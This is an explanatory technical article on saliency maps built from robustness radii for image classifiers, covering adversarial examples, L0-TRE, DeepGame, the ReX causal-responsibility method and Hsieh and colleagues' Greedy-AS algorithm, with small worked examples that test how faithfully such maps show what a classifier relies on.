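# Saliency maps from robustness radii, and how faithfully they show what an image classifier relies on

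## Saliency maps, adversarial examples and the safe radius

A saliency map is an image that scores each pixel of a picture by its importance to one prediction by an image classifier. Researchers use these maps to check what a trained network relies on, such as whether it labels a photograph "dog" because of the dog or because of the lawn behind it. One family of methods computes the scores from robustness. A researcher changes only certain pixels and measures the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. The size of that change is a robustness radius, and pixels with a small radius count as important. Researchers disagree about whether maps built from these radii show what the classifier actually relies on.

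### Scores, margins and the input gradient

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image, usually on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and returns one score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the input is 28 × 28 = 784 grey values and the output is ten scores. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score among the other classes. It stays positive as long as the prediction doesn't change and reaches zero when the two classes tie.

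The simplest saliency map is the input gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed it for a network trained on 1.2 million photographs. They began with a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image. The weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to each pixel. One backward pass through the network computes them all, and the map shows their absolute values (for a colour image, the largest value across the three channels at each pixel).

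Simonyan and colleagues also interpreted a large derivative to mean that a slight change to the pixel changes the score a lot. This is a claim about robustness, but only to very small changes. The gradient is the slope at one point, so it does not show whether the slope continues far enough for the class to flip. Their map also uses only the predicted class's score. If changing a pixel raises the score for "wolf" without affecting the score for "dog", the map gives that pixel no weight, even though the change brings a prediction of "dog" closer to flipping.

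### The distance to the nearest adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input close to the original that the classifier puts in a different class. Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, show a road sign that a network correctly classifies as "go right or straight" but, after a slight alteration, classifies as "go left or straight". Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, add the condition that a human judge must still put both images in the same class. Nobody can consult a judge about every candidate image, so researchers assume that a judge would put two images in the same class whenever they are close enough.

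Researchers commonly use four measures of how close an altered image is to the original. The L0 norm counts the pixels that changed, L1 adds up the sizes of all the changes, L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, and L-infinity is the largest single change. (L0 is not strictly a norm, since doubling every change leaves the count the same.) The same alteration can be small by one measure and large by another. For example, turning one pixel of an MNIST digit from black to white is the smallest possible change in L0 and the largest possible in L-infinity. The choice of norm can alter the resulting saliency map.

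The robustness radius, or maximum safe radius, is the distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example, measured in a chosen norm. In *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018) describe it as the radius of the largest ball around the input in which every image gets the same label.

Saliency maps need a version of this that distinguishes between pixels. Let S be a set of pixels. The restricted radius of S is the size of the smallest change *d* that alters the class while leaving everything outside S untouched:

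r(S) = min ‖d‖, such that class(x + d) ≠ class(x), and dᵢ = 0 for every pixel i outside S.

Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020) give this definition in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* and build a method on it. For images, every pixel of x + d must also stay between 0 and 1. If no permitted change alters the class, the radius is infinite. Enlarging S can only lower r(S) or leave it unchanged, because every change available before is still available. If S contains every pixel, r(S) is the ordinary robustness radius. A researcher can also let S be a single pixel, to test the effect of changing it alone, or every pixel outside a chosen group, to test how well the prediction holds with that group fixed.

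### Upper bounds, lower bounds and the cost of an exact answer

An attack is a search for an adversarial example. Hsieh and colleagues use projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the image in a direction that works against the current prediction and, after each step, moves it back into the allowed region. Confining the attack to S takes one extra operation, setting the change to zero at all other pixels. If the attack succeeds at distance 0.7, the radius is at most 0.7. A failed attack gives no bound, since a better search might have succeeded.

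A verifier gives a lower bound on the safe radius by proving that no adversarial example exists within some distance of the input. One way to prove this is to limit how fast the scores can change. If the margin can fall by at most K for each unit of distance, it cannot reach zero at any distance below margin/K. Wu and colleagues use such limits, known as Lipschitz constants, to replace the infinitely many images around an input with a finite grid and to bound the error this introduces. If the estimate of K is ten times too high, the proven distance is ten times shorter than it would be with the correct K.

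The two bounds sometimes meet. Ruan and colleagues computed both for AlexNet, an eight-layer image classifier, and for one photograph both were two pixels in the L0 norm, which gives the exact radius for that image. A gap between the bounds matters more for a saliency map than for a single safety figure, because the map compares many radii and the gap can differ between them. If an attack does badly on one set of pixels, that set looks less important than it is.

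The exact safe radius is hard to compute. The usual networks consist of units called ReLUs, each of which passes on its input if positive and outputs zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between on and off, the whole network is a linear function and the computation is easy. But thirty units have more than a billion on-off patterns, and the nearest adversarial example may lie under any pattern that some image produces. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes the problem as NP-hard for non-trivial classifiers, meaning that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Exact solvers exist for some kinds of network, but the same paper describes the computation they need as prohibitive for large networks trained in the normal way.

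Ruan and colleagues state that the L0 version is NP-hard too. Their published argument only counts the steps of one exhaustive grid search, which does not rule out a faster method, so the claim has weaker support than the general result. The search is still hard in practice, because an MNIST image has 784 single pixels to try, 306,936 pairs and about 80 million triples.

Hsieh and colleagues chose attacks for their experiments because verifiers were too slow and often gave much looser estimates. Huang and colleagues likewise found that verifiers at the time handled only small networks or gave only approximate answers.

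### A classifier with three pixels

For a linear classifier none of this difficulty arises, and one small enough to work by hand shows both why radii make a natural saliency map and where the idea first breaks down. Suppose an image has three pixels with values (0.8, 0.9, 0.5), and the margin is

3x₁ + 4x₂ + 0x₃ − 4 = 2.4 + 3.6 + 0 − 4 = 2.

The distance from a point to a linear boundary has a closed form, which *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) states for all the norms at issue here except L0: divide the margin by the length of the weight vector, measured in the dual norm. The dual of L2 is L2 itself, and L1 and L-infinity are each other's duals. The weights (3, 4, 0) have L2 length 5, so the L2 radius is 2/5 = 0.4. In L1 it is 2/4 = 0.5, and in L-infinity 2/7, about 0.29. The pixel range does not get in the way. The nearest tie in L2 lies at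 (0.56, 0.58, 0.5), a perfectly good image. (Strictly this is a tie and the class changes just beyond it, but the distance is the same.)

The restricted radius of a set of pixels comes from the same formula, using only that set's weights. For single pixels, it is 2/3 = 0.67 for the first, 2/4 = 0.5 for the second and infinity for the third, whose weight is zero. The map uses the inverse of each radius so that easily disrupted pixels score high, which gives 1.5, 2 and 0. These are the absolute weights divided by the margin. On a linear classifier, the inverse-radius map and the gradient of the margin therefore rank the pixels identically, as long as the pixel range permits the changes. The same is true of a ReLU network around an image if the boundary is close enough to reach before any unit switches. If the boundary is farther away, the two maps can differ.

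If the constant changes from −4 to −1, the weights and gradient stay the same but the margin rises to 5. To bring the margin to zero on its own, the first pixel would have to fall by 5/3 = 1.67, or the second by 5/4 = 1.25. They can fall by only 0.8 and 0.9 before reaching black, and raising them increases the margin. All three single-pixel radii are therefore infinite, and the map is blank. But the prediction is still vulnerable to changes in both pixels together. Lowering the first by 0.6 and the second by 0.8 brings the margin to zero at an L2 distance of exactly 1.

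| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Value | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Single-pixel radius, constant −4 | 0.67 | 0.5 | infinite |
| Single-pixel radius, constant −1 | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Largest fall in margin the pixel can cause | 2.4 | 3.6 | 0 |
| L2 radius with the pixel fixed, constant −1 | infinite | infinite | 1 |

An attack can also fail if it ignores the pixel range until the end. If pixels could take any value, the smallest L1 change that removes a margin of 5 would be to lower the second pixel alone by 1.25. An attack that finds this change and then clips the result to the legal range ends with the second pixel at 0, a margin of 1.4 and the class unchanged. Lowering the second pixel to 0 and the first by 0.47 would have removed the margin within the legal range, at a distance of 1.37. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier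 against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) found that the main attacks of its day usually relied on clipping, and proposed building the range into the optimisation from the start.

We should expect blank maps when no single pixel can change the predicted class. One remedy is to measure how far changing each pixel can lower the score, without requiring the class to change, as in the "subspace sensitivity" of Ruan and colleagues. The table's fifth row does this for the margin and restores the ranking. Another remedy is to let pixels vary in groups, though there are many groups to try. Hsieh and colleagues observe that two features that seem irrelevant separately may matter when combined, as is the case for the first two pixels here.

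One can also reverse the procedure, fixing one pixel and freeing the others. With the first pixel fixed, the rest can lower the margin by at most 3.6, and with the second fixed, by at most 2.4, so the prediction holds both times. With only the third fixed, the prediction still fails at distance 1. This version separates the two pixels that matter from the one that does not, but it cannot rank the first against the second. The remedies therefore give different maps even for a weighted sum of three pixels.

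### Faithful, plausible, and the trouble with removing a pixel

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what the classifier relies on, and plausible if it looks sensible to a person. Suppose the third pixel in the example falls on a dog's face and the other two on the lawn. A faithful map leaves the face dark because that pixel's weight is zero, but most viewers would prefer a map that highlights it.

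Plausibility and faithfulness are easy to confuse because plausibility is much easier to measure. Huang and colleagues define a valid explanation of a single prediction as one that human users rank sufficiently high, which is a standard of plausibility. Simonyan and colleagues used their gradient maps to locate objects in a 2013 competition and reached a 46.4% error rate, against 29.9% for the winner, although they had trained their network on class labels alone. This is good evidence that the maps tend to fall on the object, but only indirect evidence of what the network relies on. If a network relied on an object's usual surroundings, a faithful map would miss the object.

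A direct test of faithfulness would remove a pixel and measure the change in the classifier's score. But a classifier needs a number in every position, so the experimenter has to replace the pixel with a substitute, called the baseline value. Black is a common choice. Hsieh and colleagues point out that it favours bright pixels, because blacking out a white pixel changes it far more than blacking out a dark one, so the explanation for a picture of a dark-coloured dog may leave out the dog. They prove that for a broad class of methods, including the widely used integrated gradients, any pixel whose value equals the baseline gets an importance score of exactly zero, however much the prediction depends on it.

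Other substitutes for the deleted pixels have problems too. Blurring does not change a region that is already blurred, and filling the gap with a generative model introduces that model's biases. Tests that score a map by deleting its highest-ranked pixels have the same problem. Hsieh and colleagues varied the baseline in such tests and found that methods that assume a black baseline did much better as the test's baseline got closer to black.

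Robustness radii need no baseline, which is a large part of their appeal. In the first version of the example, with the constant at −4, if the third pixel has a weight of −4 and a value of 0, the margin is still 2. A removal method that blacks out pixels gives this one a score of zero, because it is already black. Its restricted radius is 2/4 = 0.5, the same as the second pixel's, because brightening it by that much produces a tie. Some bias against black pixels remains, though, because the limits of the pixel range partly serve as a baseline. If the weight were +4, only darkening the pixel could hurt the prediction, and a black pixel cannot get darker, so its radius would be infinite.

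Opinions differ on whether a classifier relies on a pixel just because the prediction is easy to overturn there. The black pixel with the weight of −4 contributes nothing to the sum and the second pixel contributes 3.6, yet the prediction is equally easy to overturn at either. Hsieh and colleagues would count the black pixel as relevant because the prediction depends on its being dark, much as a 7 stays a 7 only if nobody draws in the stroke that would make it a 9. A sceptic would answer that the radius shows where the prediction could be broken, which may not be part of what produced it. On the same page, Ruan and colleagues present their map as a measure of each pixel's contribution to the decision and explain its bright areas as vulnerable to perturbation.

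## Measuring importance by how much changing a pixel can hurt the prediction

Ruan et al. and Wu et al., overlapping groups of verification researchers based mainly at Oxford and Liverpool, wanted safe radii as evidence that a neural network is safe enough for uses such as driving. Their saliency maps were a by-product. To find the fewest pixels that can flip a prediction, a program has to calculate how much changing each pixel can hurt the prediction, and it can then display those numbers as an image with almost no extra computation.

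There is a good case for taking this by-product of verification seriously, because anyone who puts a classifier in a car needs to know which pixels could make its prediction wrong if dirt or a sticker altered them. A gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes, and a deletion test tries only one replacement value. The verification researchers consider every value a pixel can take, query the classifier itself rather than a simplified model of it, and can in principle bound the error of their search.

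### How L0-TRE computes the scores

Ruan and colleagues call their program L0-TRE. It uses the classifier's confidence in each class, which is usually the output of softmax, a function that converts the class scores into positive numbers adding up to 1. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose a number t, starting at 1, and list every set of t pixels in the image.
2. For each set, let its pixels take any values from 0 to 1 while the rest of the image stays as it is, and find the values that push the confidence in the predicted class lowest. The fall from the original confidence is the "subspace sensitivity" of that set.
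3. Sort the sets by sensitivity, largest first.
4. Apply the most damaging change from the top set. If the class survives, conclude that no change to t or fewer pixels can alter it, which gives a lower bound. If the class changes, the smallest adversarial example alters t pixels and the search is over.
5. For an upper bound, apply the recorded changes one after another, in order, until the class changes. Then restore any altered pixels that the misclassification doesn't need, and count the rest.
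6. Raise t by one and repeat until the bounds meet or time runs out.

The saliency map consists of the sensitivities from step 2 with t = 1.

Step 2 involves infinitely many pixel values, so L0-TRE tries only a grid of them. If the grid step is 0.25, every legal value lies within 0.125 of a grid value. If the confidence has a Lipschitz constant of K, the true minimum for one pixel is at most 0.125 × K below the lowest confidence found on the grid. When K = 8, this bound is 1, which is uninformative because confidence only ranges from 0 to 1. Ruan and colleagues used steps of 0.25 to 0.5 and did not report K for the networks they tested.

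The search takes modest computation for single pixels, but the amount grows quickly as more pixels are changed together. Twenty MNIST images have 20 × 784 = 15,680 pixels, and each pixel needs a separate one-dimensional search. With four grid values per pixel, the classifier has to process 62,720 altered images, which a graphics processor can handle in large batches. Searching all pairs of pixels in the same twenty images requires about 98 million altered images.

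The argument for the lower bound also has a gap. Step 4 tests only the set that lowers the confidence most, and the proof assumes that if any set of t pixels can change the class, this one can. That holds for two classes but can fail for three. Suppose the pixel that lowers "dog" most brings it to 0.38 and leaves "wolf" at 0.32 and "fox" at 0.30, so the answer is still "dog". Another pixel might lower "dog" only to 0.45 but raise "wolf" to 0.50, which changes the answer. The program could easily fix this by checking every class's confidence, since the classifier has already returned them all for every grid image. Without this check, the bounds may not give the exact radius even when they meet, as they did for the AlexNet photograph.

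### Two pixels out of 196

Ruan and colleagues tested a small network on 5,300 MNIST digits, shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels. The mean radius was 2.1 pixels. The t = 1 round alone gave an estimate of 1.97 and took under a tenth of a second per image. They take this as a sign that the fast computation is a good approximation.

It is weaker evidence for the single-pixel map. Each estimate is the midpoint between a lower and an upper bound, and an average of midpoints can be accurate even when the bounds are far apart. For one digit, the upper bound after the first round was 27 pixels, and the second round, which tested pairs, cut the uncertainty from 26 pixels to 1. The single-pixel scores for that digit were a poor guide to which pixels could change the predicted class when altered together.

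Still, a radius of about two pixels is very small. Ruan and colleagues cite two earlier papers in which changing one pixel was enough to change the predictions of several networks trained on CIFAR-10 (a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes) or on pictures of traffic lights. Their own attacks on a CIFAR-10 network altered 2.62 pixels on average. They also cite an experiment in which people were far less sensitive. Nearly all of its 349 participants still recognised the images when fewer than 5.61% of the pixels were distorted, which is about 44 pixels of an MNIST digit.

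These attacks show that changing one pixel can change a classifier's answer, which is the best reason for scoring pixels one at a time. They don't show that the classifier normally relies on that pixel. The attacker searches hundreds of pixels for one that works, and may give it a value that no camera would record there. The networks are also old and were not especially accurate. The CIFAR-10 network, from 2018, classified 78.3% of its test images correctly.

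### What the map shows

In the three-pixel example with the constant at −1, the largest falls in the margin (2.4 and 3.6) gave a ranking even though the map of inverse radii was blank. That ranking depends on the pixel values as well as the weights. If the second pixel had a value of 0.5 instead of 0.9, it could lower the margin by only 2.0 and would rank below the first, although its weight is still larger.

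The most damaging value is black for both of these pixels, and it would be white for a pixel with a negative weight. On a linear classifier, this method amounts to replacing each pixel with whichever end of the range hurts the prediction more. As with robustness radii, the researcher doesn't have to choose a baseline value.

But Ruan and colleagues measure the fall in confidence, and softmax compresses high confidences. If the example has only two classes, a margin of 5 corresponds to a confidence of 0.993, and blacking out the second pixel lowers this to 0.80. If we add 5 to the constant, the same change lowers the confidence only from 0.99995 to 0.998. The pixel's score is more than a hundred times smaller, even though the classifier uses the pixel in the same way.

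This may matter for the photographs they tested. The image on which AlexNet has a radius of two pixels comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For the same image, they estimated a radius of 15 pixels for VGG-16, a 16-layer network from 2014, but that estimate is very uncertain. A run that tests only single pixels cannot raise the lower bound above 2, so if the estimate is a midpoint, as their definition implies, the smallest attack they found must have altered nearly 30 pixels.

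Ruan and colleagues' map for AlexNet has a large bright area, while they report no vulnerable areas at all for VGG-16. They interpret brightness as vulnerability, so the maps mean that AlexNet is fragile on this image and VGG-16 is not. But VGG-16 must have used some part of the photograph to classify it, even though its map is dark. The map could be dark because the classification depends a little on each of many pixels, or because the network was so confident that changing any single pixel made no visible difference. Ruan and colleagues don't test whether the maps faithfully measure each pixel's contribution.

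### DeepGame and the robustness of regions

People describe pictures in terms of objects and regions, so single pixels are an awkward unit for an explanation. Wu and colleagues divide the whole image into non-overlapping groups of pixels, which they call "features". Their program, DeepGame, treats the search for an adversarial example as a game. One player picks a feature, and the other changes one value inside it by a fixed amount. They take turns until the predicted class changes or the total change exceeds a set distance.

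One player picks the features, and the other changes their values, always seeking the shortest route to an adversarial example. If the player who picks the features cooperates, the two of them find the maximum safe radius. If that player competes by picking the features where progress is hardest, the distance the other player needs to reach an adversarial example is what Wu and colleagues call feature robustness.

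They illustrate a simpler version, in which the attacker picks one feature and keeps to it, with a picture of a cat outdoors. An attacker who can alter any pixel needs to alter two to change the prediction. An attacker confined to the sky or to the cat needs three, one confined to the trees needs four, and one confined to the grass needs five. These counts are restricted radii in the L0 norm. An attacker with a budget of four pixels fails only if confined to the grass, and one with a budget of seven succeeds anywhere.

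Cooperative play gives one distance for the whole image, so it can't rank the regions. Confining the attacker to one region at a time does produce a ranking, with the sky and the cat as the most vulnerable. This ranking partly reflects size, though. A large stretch of sky may look fragile simply because the attacker has more pixels to change.

In one experiment, Wu and colleagues split a CIFAR-10 picture of a ship into ten features, ordered by how sensitive the network was to their pixels. In each of the three most sensitive features, altering a single dimension (one colour channel of one pixel) changed the class. After three rounds of search, the ninth feature was the hardest to attack, and the class changed at an L2 distance of 1.75. The agreement between sensitivity and ease of attack is encouraging, but some agreement was to be expected because they had used the network's sensitivity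 to define the features.

For a speed-limit sign, changing a single pixel in any one of the five most sensitive features was enough to produce an adversarial example. In at least one other feature, the search found none within the allowed distance, though one may still exist.

The bounds can also be too loose to support a saliency map. For one MNIST image of a 4, the upper bound on the safe radius was 2.84, more than 200 times the lower bound of 0.012. Each round of the search took minutes and sometimes hours.

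### Causal responsibility maps

Both programs change pixels in an otherwise intact picture. Daniel Kroening and Youcheng Sun, who had worked on L0-TRE, worked with Hana Chockler and David Kelly to ask instead how much of the picture one would have to hide before a given part became decisive. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting program, ReX. The paper's latest journal version appeared in June 2026.

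The idea comes from a philosophical and mathematical theory of what it means for one particular event to cause another. In the standard example, a motion passes 6 to 5, so each supporter is decisive and has a responsibility of 1, the maximum. If the motion passes 11 to 0, five others would have to switch sides before any one supporter became decisive, so each has a responsibility of 1/(5 + 1) = 1/6. For an image, parts of the picture correspond to voters, and masking a part with a fixed value corresponds to switching a vote. Responsibility resembles a robustness radius because it depends on how many changes are needed to reach an image in which the part is decisive.

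Chockler and colleagues give two formulas. They define a pixel's responsibility as 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains it, where an explanation is a minimal set of pixels that produces the original class when everything else is masked. In an example from *You Only Explain Once* (2023), a part that is enough alone scores 1, and if five parts are needed together, each scores 1/5. The algorithm from Chockler and colleagues instead uses the voting rule, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other parts to mask before masking this one changes the class. They describe the second formula as an approximation of the first, but the two can rank the same cases in opposite orders. The table shows the responsibility of part A.

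| When the classifier keeps its answer | Definition: smallest sufficient set | Algorithm: fewest other parts masked |
|---|---|---|
| Only if A and B are both visible | 1/2 | 1 |
| If either A or B is visible | 1 | 1/2 |

The definition gives higher scores to parts of the image that can produce the answer alone, while the algorithm gives higher scores to parts whose removal changes the answer, so the meaning of a bright region on a responsibility map depends on which formula produced it. In the paper's worked example, which follows the definition, two quarters of an image are needed together and each gets 0.5.

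Neither formula is practical to compute exactly for every pixel, so ReX works from coarse to fine. It cuts the image at random into four rectangles, masks them in every combination and records which combinations keep the original class. Then it cuts up the rectangles in the smallest successful combination in the same way, until the pieces contain fewer than 10 pixels or all four score the same. It repeats this process from 20 random starting cuts and averages the scores. Finally, it adds pixels to a masked image in order of score until the original class returns. The added pixels form a small set that is sufficient for the prediction, though not always the smallest one.

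This procedure relies on the most important pixels lying inside the most important rectangles. Chockler and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail, especially for adversarial images, but say they don't see it happen in practice. A coarse search could miss a single decisive pixel in an otherwise irrelevant area, which is the kind of pixel a one-pixel attack exploits.

On ImageNet photographs and ResNet50, a 50-layer network, the sets ReX found covered 3.3% of the image on average. When Chockler and colleagues applied the same extraction step to the maps of rival methods, the sets covered 4.9% with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network, and 6.5% with LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on masked copies of the image. For a vision transformer, a newer type of network, the figure for ReX rose to 16.9%. The transformer may use more of the image,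 or it may just perform poorly on masked images. Small sets show that ReX is good at finding pixels that suffice when the rest of the image is masked, which is what it searches for, but not that the classifier uses those pixels in the same way when given the whole image.

When the experimenters deleted pixels in order of importance, the classifier's confidence fell more slowly with ReX's ranking than with several gradient-based ones, which normally counts against a map. They argue that many pictures contain several regions that would each be enough for the classification, such as four in a photograph of a starfish, so confidence falls slowly even with a good map. This is reasonable for the starfish, but the same argument could be used to defend a poor map unless somebody shows separately that the extra regions exist.

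They also pasted patches onto photographs without changing the class, and 97% of the area of ReX's explanations fell outside the patches. They describe the patches as black. ReX typically masks with the value 0, and if that means black, masking a patch changes nothing, so the test is easy for ReX.

The main drawback of this approach is having to choose a masking value. L0-TRE searches for the most damaging value of each pixel, but ReX needs a baseline value and so has the problems that come with using one. According to *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), almost every masked image that ReX creates is also unlike the images the classifier was built for.

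Ruan and colleagues did not separate the features that support a prediction from the changes that would overturn it. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) do so in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, the most recent work in this line. They use ReX to find the supporting features when a brain scan is classified as showing a tumour. They consider it less useful for a scan classified as healthy, because masking can help locate a tumour but the absence of one has no location in the image.

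For healthy scans, Kelly and colleagues look for a small change that flips the classifier's answer. They find the most similar scan that the classifier labels "tumour", take the pixel values from its ReX explanation, and gradually shift the values inside a small rectangle of the healthy scan towards them. If the class doesn't change, they try a larger rectangle. They report that the altered images stay closer to the originals than those produced by methods based on generative models. Each successful change also gives an upper bound on a restricted radius. The changed region need not look like a tumour. Kelly and colleagues consider such a mismatch a discovery about the classifier, and their method is partly meant to find them.

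## Measuring importance by the smallest attack confined to a set of pixels

Hsieh and colleagues wanted a way to compare saliency maps that, unlike deletion tests, didn't depend on a baseline value. They measured how large an adversarial change to a set of pixels had to be to change the classifier's prediction, instead of deleting the pixels. They then wrote a program to find the pixels that score best on this test, and its output is a new kind of saliency map.

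They reason that changing an irrelevant pixel should not alter the classifier's prediction, even if the change is designed to do so, whereas a small change to a relevant pixel should be enough.

### Two criteria for a set of pixels

Hsieh and colleagues make two assumptions. When the important pixels stay fixed, changes to the rest of the image have little influence on the prediction. When only the important pixels may change, even small changes can easily alter it. Each assumption gives a criterion for judging a set S that a map marks as relevant:

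- **The attack criterion** (their name is Robustness-Sᵣ). Only the pixels in S may change. The restricted radius r(S) should be small.
- **The anchor criterion** (Robustness-S̄ᵣ). The pixels in S stay fixed and all the others may change. The restricted radius of those others should be large.

They describe sets that do well as "loosely necessary and sufficient" for the prediction, because the prediction changes when such a set is disturbed and stays the same when the set is left alone.

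On a linear classifier, the two criteria always agree if distances are measured in L2 and the limits on pixel values don't interfere. A set's restricted radius is then the margin divided by the L2 length of its weights. The squared weights inside and outside S add up to a fixed total, so the pixels with the largest absolute weights are the best choice under both criteria. On a deep network, an attacker can have several separate ways to reach another class, and then the criteria may conflict. The table gives invented radii for a classifier with three input pixels, A, B and C. A value of 4 means that no attack succeeded at any size tried.

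| Pixels the attacker may change | Restricted radius (invented) |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| A | 3 |
| B | 4 |
| C | 4 |
| A and B | 2.5 |
| A and C | 3 |
| B and C | 1 |
| A, B and C | 1 |

The smallest attack changes B and C together, and a larger one changes A alone. If a map may mark only one pixel, the attack criterion selects A, because only A can change the class by itself. The anchor criterion selects B, because fixing B leaves a radius of 3, compared with 2.5 for C and 1 for A.

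If the map may mark two pixels, the attack criterion selects B and C, with a radius of 1. The anchor criterion selects A and either B or C, because no attack succeeds when those two are fixed. An attack must change every pixel on a route, so fixing any one of them blocks it. The attack criterion therefore tends to select every pixel on the route that needs the smallest change, while the anchor criterion tends to select at least one pixel from each route.

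This conflict has led to opposite readings of the same measurement. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) proposes SEAMS, a method for finding pixels that are sufficient for a prediction. In one experiment on 100 ImageNet photographs, an attack was confined to the top 5% of pixels chosen by each of several methods. On one vision transformer, the smallest successful change to SEAMS's pixels was 4/255 of the brightness range, at least as large as for the sensitivity-based methods. The paper counts this in SEAMS's favour, as a sign that its pixels are stable evidence, although a larger radius is a worse result by the attack criterion.

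The invented radii show how both readings can make sense. A and B protect the prediction completely, yet they are harder to attack than B and C. The difference in the experiment was modest, though. With changes of up to 8/255, attacks on SEAMS's pixels still succeeded on 85.2% of the photographs, the lowest rate of any method on that network.

Hsieh and colleagues also argue that a map that does well on their criteria should do well when an experimenter deletes pixels, because deletion is one of the changes an attacker could make. They rightly call the connection rough, since a radius guarantees nothing about changes larger than itself, and deletions are often larger. In the earlier linear example with the constant at −4, fixing the second pixel leaves a radius of 0.67, but blacking out the first pixel changes it by 0.8 and alters the class.

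### From a ranking to a curve

Most saliency maps give every pixel a score and don't say how many pixels are relevant. Hsieh and colleagues therefore sort the pixels by score and take the top 5%, then the top 10%, and so on up to 45%. They measure the restricted L2 radius at each size, average it over 100 images, and plot it against the number of pixels. The area under the curve summarises the whole ranking:

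area = Σ (yᵢ + yᵢ₋₁)/2 × (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁),

where xᵢ is the number of pixels and yᵢ the radius. A small area is good on the attack criterion and a large one is good on the anchor criterion. Starting at 5%, which is 39 pixels of an MNIST digit, also helps to avoid the infinite radii that single pixels often have.

With the invented radii, the ranking A, B, C gives attack radii of 3, 2.5 and 1 as the set grows, and an area of 4.5. The ranking B, C, A gives 4, 1 and 1, and an area of 3.5. Its smaller area makes it the better ranking overall, even though A is the best single pixel. No ranking could be best at both of the first two sizes, because the best pair is B and C. Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, make the same point about real images, where the best set can change drastically when its size grows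 by one. A saliency map has to put the pixels in one order, so it may have to compromise between sizes.

### Greedy selection and its main weakness

There are too many possible sets to check them all, so Hsieh and colleagues build the set gradually. Their simpler algorithm, Greedy, starts with no pixels. At each step, it tries adding each remaining pixel, measures the resulting radius, and keeps the pixel that most improves the chosen criterion. Pixels added earlier get higher scores.

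On the invented radii, Greedy with the attack criterion picks A first, since 3 is less than 4. It then adds B, which lowers the radius to 2.5. It misses the pair B and C, whose radius is 1, because neither is effective alone. On a real digit, the early rounds are likely to be even less informative, since most single pixels cannot change the class at any brightness. Greedy's area on the attack criterion for MNIST was 171.56, not far from the 193.75 of a random ranking.

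### Greedy-AS and the Banzhaf value

The improved algorithm, Greedy-AS (for "set aggregation score"), scores each pixel by what it adds to many different sets. It runs as follows for the attack criterion.

1. Draw 5,000 random subsets of the pixels that it has not yet chosen.
2. Add the pixels already chosen to each subset, and estimate the restricted radius of the result. The program uses projected gradient descent with 100 steps per attack, and a binary search over the size of the change.
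3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the radius from which pixels were in the subset. Each pixel gets one coefficient.
4. Choose the 5% of pixels whose coefficients are lowest, meaning that their presence reduces the radius most.
5. Repeat with the remaining pixels until the set is large enough.

For the anchor criterion, the program fixes the selected pixels, frees the others and chooses the highest coefficients.

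If the regression used every possible subset, the coefficients in the first round would be Banzhaf values. John Banzhaf devised this measure in the 1960s to study weighted voting. A voter's Banzhaf value is the average difference that the voter makes on joining a group of other voters, with every possible group counting equally. Here the voters are pixels and the outcome is the radius:

Banzhaf value of pixel i = average of r(S with i) − r(S), over all sets S that leave out i.

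For pixel B in the invented example, there are four such sets. Adding B to the empty set leaves the radius unchanged. Adding it to A lowers the radius by 0.5, adding it to C lowers it by 3, and adding it to A and C lowers it by 2. The average is −5.5/4 = −1.375. The same calculation gives −0.875 for A and −1.125 for C, so Greedy-AS picks B, even though B alone does not lower the radius.

In the next round, B is always free to change. Adding C now lowers the radius by 3 if A is fixed and by 1.5 if A is free, an average of 2.25. Adding A lowers it by 1.5 if C is fixed and by 0 if C is free, an average of 0.75. Greedy-AS therefore adds C, which gives it the best pair, B and C.

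The regression gives the same numbers because any two pixels are both free or both fixed in exactly half of all subsets. Each pixel's coefficient is therefore the average radius when that pixel is free minus the average when it is fixed. For B this is 2.125 − 3.5 = −1.375. Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024) prove the result in *Kernel Banzhaf* for any function of a set, so it covers restricted radii.

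The first round is the same for both criteria because fixing a pixel is the reverse of freeing it, so the coefficients only change sign and B comes first. The criteria differ in the second round. With B fixed, fixing A as well raises the radius from 3 to 4, whether or not C is free, while fixing C makes no difference. The anchor version therefore ends with A and B, and the attack version ends with B and C. On a full MNIST digit, the first 39 pixels should likewise be the same under both criteria, apart from sampling error.

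An ablation by Hsieh and colleagues fits this pattern. They compared the full algorithm with a version that stops after one round and ranks all pixels by their first coefficients.

| Area on MNIST | Greedy | One round of regression | Greedy-AS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack criterion (lower is better) | 171.56 | 83.59 | 82.81 |
| Anchor criterion (higher is better) | 83.57 | 86.37 | 98.01 |

Later rounds of regression help a great deal on the anchor criterion but add little on the attack criterion, where the first round accounts for nearly all the improvement over Greedy. Hsieh and colleagues say repeating the regression helps because a single round gives equal weight to interactions among all pixels, when the interactions that matter are those with the most important pixels.

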